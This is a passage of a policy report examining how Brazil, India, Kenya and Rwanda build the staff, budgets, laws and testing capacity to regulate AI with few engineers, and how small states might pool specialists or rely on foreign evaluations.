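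Johnson and colleagues' interviews provide some evidence that governments can build expertise by using AI products. One city's chief information officer welcomed the chance to evaluate AI systems independently, partly because it strengthened local expertise. Another city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked. The vendor shared no evaluations and gave no advice on conducting one, so city employees developed their own measures. Both cities, however, were testing the products as well as using them. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought monitoring performance should be the vendor's job, and officials who leave it to the vendor have less opportunity to learn.

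The finance survey offers weaker support. Fernández and colleagues argue that supervisors who adopt AI slowly will be less able to assess the models that banks use. In the survey, 54 percent of supervisors said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools, and very few had made much use of generative AI. But a shortage of skilled staff could explain both findings, because an authority without engineers will struggle to adopt AI and to supervise it. Neither study measured officials' skills before and after a purchase.

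A British project may be a better test. In January 2026 Anthropic said it would help build an AI assistant for the government's website, starting with advice for jobseekers. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside civil servants so that the government can later maintain the system itself. If those civil servants can find and fix the assistant's mistakes after the engineers leave, they will have gained skills that an AI regulator could use.

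## How do governments in the Global South regulate AI with few specialists?

In Brazil, India, Kenya and Rwanda, most of the officials who oversee AI also have other duties, such as enforcing data protection law or licensing telephone companies. Small agencies in these countries have stopped large technology companies from doing things that were plainly unlawful. There is much less evidence that they can check a company's technical claims.

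| | Brazil | India | Kenya | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | data protection agency (ANPD) | IT ministry and its AI Safety Institute | data protection commissioner | ICT ministry, with the utilities regulator (RURA) |
| Legal powers | data protection and child safety law; AI powers depend on pending bills | existing laws; the institute cannot compel companies | data protection law | data protection law, which the cybersecurity authority enforces; RURA licenses telecoms |
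| Total staff | 157 civil servants, 218 people in all (2025) | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| Technical staff | no separate figure | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| Budget | R$13.96 million, mostly excluding salaries (2025) | 204.6 million rupees over five years for safe and trusted AI | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
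| Who drafted the policy | a committee of jurists | a committee chaired by a computer scientist | the ICT ministry, with German and EU support | the ministry and RURA, with German support and a policy institute |
| Main AI policy | bill, still before the Chamber in November 2026 | guidelines, November 2025 | strategy, March 2025 | policy, April 2023 |

Comparable staff numbers for India, Kenya and Rwanda are hard to find.

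### Brazil's data protection agency

Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, began work in November 2020 with 36 posts. It borrowed all its officials from other public bodies and relied on the Presidency's contracts for basic equipment, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). It had 50 civil servants in 2021 and 157 in 2025. Contractors and interns brought the total to 218 in September 2025, according to *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, slides for the Chamber of Deputies by the agency's president (Ortunho Junior, 2025). The slides don't show how many of the 218 were engineers.

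While its staff tripled, the ANPD's discretionary budget fell from R$38.1 million in 2022 to R$13.96 million (about $2.6 million) in 2025. This budget covers things like computers, contractors and the building. It was the smallest among the 12 federal agencies that Ortunho Junior compared, and the film agency's was about three times as large. He put the ANPD's 2026 budget at R$15.6 million and estimated that the agency would need R$24.7 million even if it did not expand. The ANPD has since reported an increase.

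Most of the staff are still on loan, and 27.6 percent left in 2025. The agency counted this as a success because its target was to stay below 35 percent. But if people kept leaving at the 2025 rate, about 38 percent of today's staff would remain in three years (0.724³). An official who learned to read model evaluations would probably leave before the methods went out of date.

Between 2021 and late 2025 the agency completed only 27 inspections and imposed only six sanctions. Its enforcement unit took an average of 474 days to decide the sanction cases it finished in 2023 and 609 days for those it finished in 2024. It finished none in 2025, and that year the agency published neither of the two regulations it had planned. These delays could reflect a shortage of lawyers rather than of technical skill, but the agency's own remedy for 2026 includes more enforcement staff and more training.

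### The bills that would make it an AI regulator

Brazil's Senate unanimously passed a general AI bill (PL 2338) in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on it in May 2026 but repeatedly postponed the vote (TozziniFreire, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*, 2026). In July the Chamber put the vote off until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill had still not become law on 5 November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

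Part of the difficulty is constitutional. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* explains that only the executive can propose a law that creates administrative structures, so the government had to send a second bill to set up the supervisory system. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* summarises that bill, which the government introduced in December 2025. The ANPD would supervise AI wherever no sector regulator does. It could issue binding rules on reporting incidents and on algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation describes how its system might harm people. It could also publish a list of high-risk uses and ask what data went into high-risk public-sector systems.

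These powers would give the agency a lot to review. If it received 2,000 impact assessments a year and a proper review took two days, the reviews would take 4,000 person-days, or the full-time work of 20 people who each work 200 days a year. Without staff who can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one, the agency would mostly file the assessments without evaluating them.

The bill would also place the ANPD under a council on which it would sit with up to five ministers. According to the text reproduced by the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB (2026), this council would be the highest body for forming and supervising AI policy. If the ANPD found a serious fault in a project favoured by one of their ministries, it might have to defend the finding in front of that minister.

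In *PL 2338* (ANPD, 2024), staff at Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, proposed amendments to the country's AI bill that would give the agency a leading role in AI regulation. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that a committee of jurists appointed by the legislature drafted the bill over a year. Brazil therefore did not need foreign consultants to write its law, but the committee's expertise was mainly legal.

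The agency has selected candidates for up to 213 temporary posts lasting up to five years, and it began calling them up in March 2026. *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026) created a permanent career in data protection regulation, with 200 posts. In June the government authorised an exam to fill 50 of them, and MLex, in *Brazil’s ANPD gets approval to hold new public service exam* (2026), expects those specialists to start in early 2027. Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, estimate that the agency could have more than 400 staff in 2026, but that figure counts posts that may not all be filled.

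### Learning from three start-ups

Without waiting for the law, the ANPD is running a regulatory sandbox in which companies try out AI products under its supervision. Its partners are the UN Development Programme, the University of São Paulo and a regional development bank. The ANPD chose three companies: Metatext, which works on the security of AI agents; Synapse AI, which works on managing railways in real time; and Prevvine, which works on a medical assistant.

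The first cycle began in March 2026. According to TozziniFreire, Metatext uses synthetic data to reduce risks, while Synapse AI replaces names and other identifiers before working with data in a secure environment. Prevvine has medical professionals assess its system with a tool called HarpIA. In its first progress report, in July, the agency found that communication between the companies and the university's AI centre needed to improve.

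The sandbox is a cheap way for officials to see how AI systems work, and the companies have a reason to cooperate. But unless ANPD staff help run the tests before it closes in December, the university may gain the expertise instead of the agency, as can happen when an agency hires a consultant. The three start-ups also volunteered, so working with them can't teach the agency much about getting information from a large developer that is reluctant to share it.

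### India's university network

India has chosen not to write a general AI law for now. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted the AI governance guidelines that the IT ministry published in November 2025. Its members included officials, a Microsoft researcher and a law firm partner. Under the guidelines, existing regulators apply existing laws, a group of senior officials coordinates the regulators, and an expert committee advises the group.

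The government announced the AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute is a hub for universities and research bodies and does not have a large laboratory staff of its own. The government's AI programme had already funded university teams to work on bias, algorithm auditing and making models forget data. Universities can employ specialists whom a ministry could not recruit, so the government does not need to change its pay scales. However, an academic who teaches most of the week cannot start testing a model the day it arrives, and the institute has no power to demand access to models.

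In 2024 the cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees for the programme over five years, of which 204.6 million, or 0.2 percent, was for "safe and trusted AI". That is about 41 million rupees a year. If a researcher cost 3 million rupees a year, it would pay for 13 researchers, with almost nothing left for computing.

By late 2025 India's programme had arranged subsidised access to more than 38,000 chips for start-ups and researchers, mostly through private cloud companies. The secure facility that American scientists have proposed for testing advanced models could need as few as 128. India could therefore find the computing power for serious tests more easily than most countries, but it would also need to hire people to run the tests, and developers would have to give them access to the models.

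One episode suggests why Indian officials became cautious about imposing strict rules. On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry advised platforms to get government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. It did not explain how officials would decide which models qualified. After start-ups and investors protested, the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

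The ministry has since preferred narrower duties. In February 2026 it amended its internet rules to require labels on AI-generated content. An official can easily see whether a label is there, but finding unlabelled AI content takes a reliable detector or a complaint. India's data protection law also covers AI companies that handle personal data and allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but most of its duties do not apply until May 2027.

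### Kenya's commissioner

Kenya launched a national AI strategy in March 2025. It sets priorities for 2025 to 2030 but is not a law. The data protection commissioner holds most of the power to act against an AI company, under a 2019 law that draws heavily on the EU's GDPR.

The commissioner can investigate a company and order it to change what it does, but the fines are low. The maximum is 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Even if the commissioner had enough engineers to identify every violator without error, the fine alone would not give a company a financial reason to pay for a $50,000 safeguard.

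Orders to stop are more powerful. In 2023 a company called Worldcoin offered Kenyans cryptocurrency for scans of their irises, and thousands queued up. The government suspended the project that August. In May 2025 the High Court found that the company had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and had obtained their consent by offering a reward. It ordered the company to delete the data within seven days, under the commissioner's supervision.

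The court could establish without an engineer that the company had paid people and had not carried out a proper assessment. Supervising the deletion is harder, because the company converts each scan into a numerical code, and copies may exist in backups, in other countries or in the data used to improve its software. Unless someone knows where to look, the commissioner has to accept a certificate from the company or from an auditor it has paid.

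### How Rwanda got its AI policy

GIZ, the German government's development agency, has run an AI programme called FAIR Forward since 2019. It has worked in countries including India, Kenya and Rwanda. It advises on policy and pays for training and for open datasets in local languages. Kenya's ICT ministry developed its AI strategy with German and EU support, and published a draft for comment in January 2025, two months before the strategy's launch.

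In Rwanda, the ICT ministry and the utilities regulator, RURA, began work on a national AI policy around 2020. GIZ supported the work, and The Future Society, a non-profit policy institute, ran workshops with officials, companies and researchers and helped draft the policy. The cabinet approved it in April 2023. It mostly covers skills, data, computing and the use of AI in public services. RURA, which also regulates energy, water and transport, was to promote guidelines on ethical AI, and the ministry was to have an office for responsible AI.

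The process took about three years, which gave officials time to learn from choosing priorities, negotiating with other ministries and defending the result in cabinet. Rwanda also opened a centre for technology policy with the World Economic Forum in 2022, which gave some of the work a permanent base. But none of these tasks required anyone to test a model. RURA's staff could help write a guideline that AI should be accurate without being able to check whether a particular system met it.

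A different part of the German programme seems to have left more technical skill in Rwanda. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan start-up, worked with GIZ and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, to record people reading sentences in Kinyarwanda. Volunteers recorded more than 2,000 hours, one of the largest collections in any language in Mozilla's open speech database. The organisers learned how to build and check a dataset, and a company or regulator can still use the recordings to test speech software.

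They work for a start-up rather than for the regulator, though, so RURA would have to hire or borrow them. Donors could change this through what they require at the end of a contract. GIZ, for example, could require two officials to evaluate a real system without help, perhaps a chatbot that a ministry already uses, instead of accepting a finished policy. If the officials couldn't, the advisers would have a reason to stay another month.

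Donors also have their own interests. A European agency that pays for a strategy may steer a government towards European ideas, even unintentionally, because those are the ideas its experts know. An American company that offers free training may have a similar effect. Rwanda's policy shows little sign of such influence, since it contains few binding rules and the cabinet approved it before the EU adopted the AI Act.

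### What the readiness scores measure

Governments and donors often use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to decide what a country needs. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation, designed it to help countries follow its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. A local expert or research team answers a long set of questions about a country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. Some answers are statistics, such as internet access or the number of AI publications, and others come from documents and consultations. The assessment produces a report with recommendations and does not rank countries.

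The British consultancy Oxford Insights ranks countries in its Government AI Readiness Index. Up to its 2024 edition, the index combined about 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. It mainly measured whether a government was ready to use AI in public services. A later edition reorganised the indicators.

A country could raise its score considerably by publishing a national AI strategy. One of the four parts of the government heading, "vision", depended on whether the country had published one. If the three headings counted equally, and so did the parts within each, publishing a first strategy added 100 ÷ (3 × 4), or about 8 points out of 100. A ministry could get those points by hiring a consultant for six months, while hiring an engineer who could find a mistake in a company's test report would not have raised the score directly.

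The UNESCO assessment comes closer, because the team talks to officials and can record that a regulator has nobody with technical training. But it relies largely on what people say about their own institutions, as do the Turing Institute's interviews with British regulators, so it cannot show whether staff have the skills they claim.

UNESCO could test regulators' technical skill at little cost by sending 20 of them the same invented report on an AI model, with ten mistakes in it. Two might be missing documents, which any careful official could spot. The others might require technical knowledge to find, such as a test of the wrong version of the model, refusals counted as failures, or a margin of error that crosses the danger threshold. A regulator that found only the missing documents would learn that it needed to hire technical specialists. Few agencies would want their results published,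 so UNESCO would probably have to keep them private.

### Sharing experts

Small states could pool their specialists. Suppose eight countries can each afford two testers, and an evaluation takes five people 20 days. No country could run one alone at that pace. Together they could form three teams and complete about 30 evaluations a year.

Five small island states in the Eastern Caribbean have shared a regional telecoms authority, ECTEL, since 2000. Its specialists advise on licences and technical rules, while each state's own commission keeps the power to issue licences. A shared AI team could likewise test systems and report the results, leaving each government to decide how to respond, though every government would still need someone who could understand the reports.

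Setting up a shared agency can take years. African governments adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019 and it came into force in 2021, but the agency got its first director general only in 2025. Governments could share an AI team without a treaty if they started with a contract between a few regulators and a university.

Data protection authorities already have networks that could help with this. The ANPD leads both the Ibero-American and the Portuguese-speaking networks, and Ortunho Junior lists partner authorities in countries including Britain, Spain, Argentina and Angola. These networks mostly share experience rather than staff. They would still be a good place to agree on a common test report or list of questions for developers, so that a company could not give each country a different answer.

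### Relying on somebody else's tests

A small state could also accept evaluations from abroad, as many medicines regulators do when they rely on a larger agency's review of a new drug. This makes sense for dangers that are the same everywhere. If UK AISI finds that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, Rwanda gains little by repeating the test. Accepting the result would free its specialists to work on problems that UK AISI doesn't test for.

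A foreign evaluation done only in English can miss a model's failures in other languages. If a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests in English but only 90 percent in Swahili, five times as many get through in Swahili. In 2025 Kenya joined several governments' institutes, including those of Singapore and Japan, in testing models' safeguards in ten languages, one of which was Swahili. Kenya could contribute knowledge of the language that its richer partners needed, because a British engineer can't easily judge whether an answer in Swahili is dangerous, insulting or merely odd.

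The main risk is that the foreign institute keeps its findings to itself or, like the American centre, has to stop publishing them. An export order could also cut off access to the model, as happened to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a country with less influence would be unlikely to get an exception. A state that plans to rely on foreign evaluations should therefore get a written right to see them and try to have more than one supplier.

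### Rules that a non-engineer can enforce

Brazil's professional and sector regulators have written their own AI rules while Congress delays, and the rules differ greatly in how much skill it takes to check compliance. The federal medical council's resolution, in force since August 2026, bans AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly and leaves the final decision to the doctor. An inspector can check the ban by looking at what patients received. The telecoms regulator requires operators to follow eight principles when they use AI, including reliability, fairness and explainability. To check whether a fraud detector is fair, someone has to choose a definition of fairness, get the data and measure the error rates for different groups.

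A doctor could satisfy the medical rule by approving every suggestion from the software in two seconds, because the doctor would still formally make the final decision. The same problem would arise under a narrower consumer bill that would give people a right to have a human review automated decisions. A committee of the Chamber approved the bill in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). An official could check whether a review took place, how long it lasted, and how often reviewers changed the result. If they changed only one decision in 10,000, either the software is extremely accurate or the reviewers aren't really checking its decisions. The bill would also require audits for discrimination, which need far more skill than these checks.

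Simple rules won't catch everything, but they let an agency with few specialists do some things well from the start. They are least useful for the most advanced models, whose dangers may not be visible in how a product is sold or used.

### Starting with the government's own systems

Governments could practise regulating AI on the systems they use themselves. A ministry that buys AI can require the code, the test results and a trial period in its contract without a new law. Mistakes in welfare payments or policing can also harm poor citizens more than most private uses of AI do. Brazil's second bill would partly take this approach by letting the ANPD ask about the data behind high-risk systems in the public sector.

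The agency would have to be willing to embarrass other parts of the state. A data protection authority whose budget depends on the finance ministry may hesitate to report that the tax office's software is discriminatory. American cities also had trouble getting basic facts from vendors, and a small country will often have less bargaining power than a large city. It would help if several governments put the same demands in their contracts, because a vendor can give up one government's business more easily than that of ten.

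### Did they copy Brussels?

Critics say that governments in the Global South adopt European laws they can't enforce. In these four countries, this criticism applies more to data protection than to AI. Brazil, Kenya and Rwanda all have data laws that resemble the GDPR. India's guidelines advised against a general AI law, and neither Kenya's strategy nor Rwanda's policy imposes duties like those in the EU's AI Act.

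Brazil's AI bill is the obvious exception. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. But it would also require companies to pay rights holders when they use copyrighted works to train commercial AI systems, which The Rio Times describes as stricter than the approach in the EU, Japan or the United States. The technology industry has warned that this could push model training to other countries. The Chamber may still change the bill, and significant changes would send it back to the Senate.

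It is easier for a country to copy the text of the EU's AI Act than the institutions that make it work. The Act relies on private assessment bodies, technical standards, 60 outside experts and an office with its own safety unit. A country that adopted the Act's duties without these would have to accept most of what companies told it. Its officials might also get used to ignoring violations, as development researchers have seen with other "best practice" laws.

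Supporters of such laws reply that an agency grows because the law gives it something to do. The ANPD's growth is some evidence for this. On 17 September 2025 Brazil passed a law to protect children online. On the same day the president's government made the ANPD responsible for enforcing it, turned it into a full regulatory agency and created its 200 career posts. The ANPD probably wouldn't have got those posts without new duties.

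The agency's duties began at once, but the first 50 permanent specialists should arrive in early 2027, more than a year later. The agency's budget had fallen by 63 percent in the years before, while its workload grew, so a law doesn't guarantee money either. The new posts are for data protection and children's safety as well as AI, and the agency could fill most of them with lawyers.

A law can also give a small agency bargaining power before it has many experts. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train its AI models and threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day. Meta could easily afford the fine, but it did not want to lose access to one of its largest markets or fight a public case about children's photographs. It agreed to tell users more clearly how it used their posts and to make it easier to opt out, and the agency lifted the ban at the end of August.

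Brazil's data protection agency, with fewer than 150 civil servants, got a better deal from Meta than it would have got by asking. It relied on data protection law that Brazil had largely borrowed from Europe. But it couldn't easily confirm that Meta had left out the posts of everyone who objected, because that would require access to the training data and someone who knew how to search it. Kenya or Rwanda might not have got any concessions, because a company loses less by leaving a smaller market.

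A country with few engineers could start by requiring each company to tell users how it uses their data, and fund engineers whenever it adds a duty that is harder to enforce. It could also require developers to hand over the safety documents they have already given to the EU. This would take developers very little extra work, though officials would need enough skill to understand the documents.

### Where richer countries could learn from them

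Brazil and India have built digital systems for the public on a scale that few rich countries can match. Brazil's central bank designed and runs Pix, an instant payment system that most Brazilian adults use, and also regulates the banks that connect to it. Serpro, a state-owned technology company, helps run the government's online portal, gov.br, which had more than 170 million active accounts in 2025, according to Serpro's *Relatório da Administração*. India's digital identity system covers more than a billion people.

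This matters for regulation because engineers who keep such systems running already know how to read logs, investigate failures and reject poor work from a supplier. A central bank that runs a payment system can check why a payment failed without having to ask a bank. European and American agencies have often outsourced this kind of work and then found it hard to judge.

An engineer who can keep a payment system online may not know how to elicit a dangerous ability from a language model. But that engineer could probably learn to run an evaluation faster than a lawyer could, and already works for the government. The ANPD could borrow ten people from Serpro for a year while it waits for its own specialists to pass their exam.

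The agency would have to keep Serpro's engineers away from some of the most important cases. Serpro supplies technology to ministries across the government, so if one of its AI systems wrongly refused someone a benefit, its engineers would be checking their colleagues' work, much as Boeing's engineers did. For those cases, the agency could turn to a university or to engineers from the central bank.
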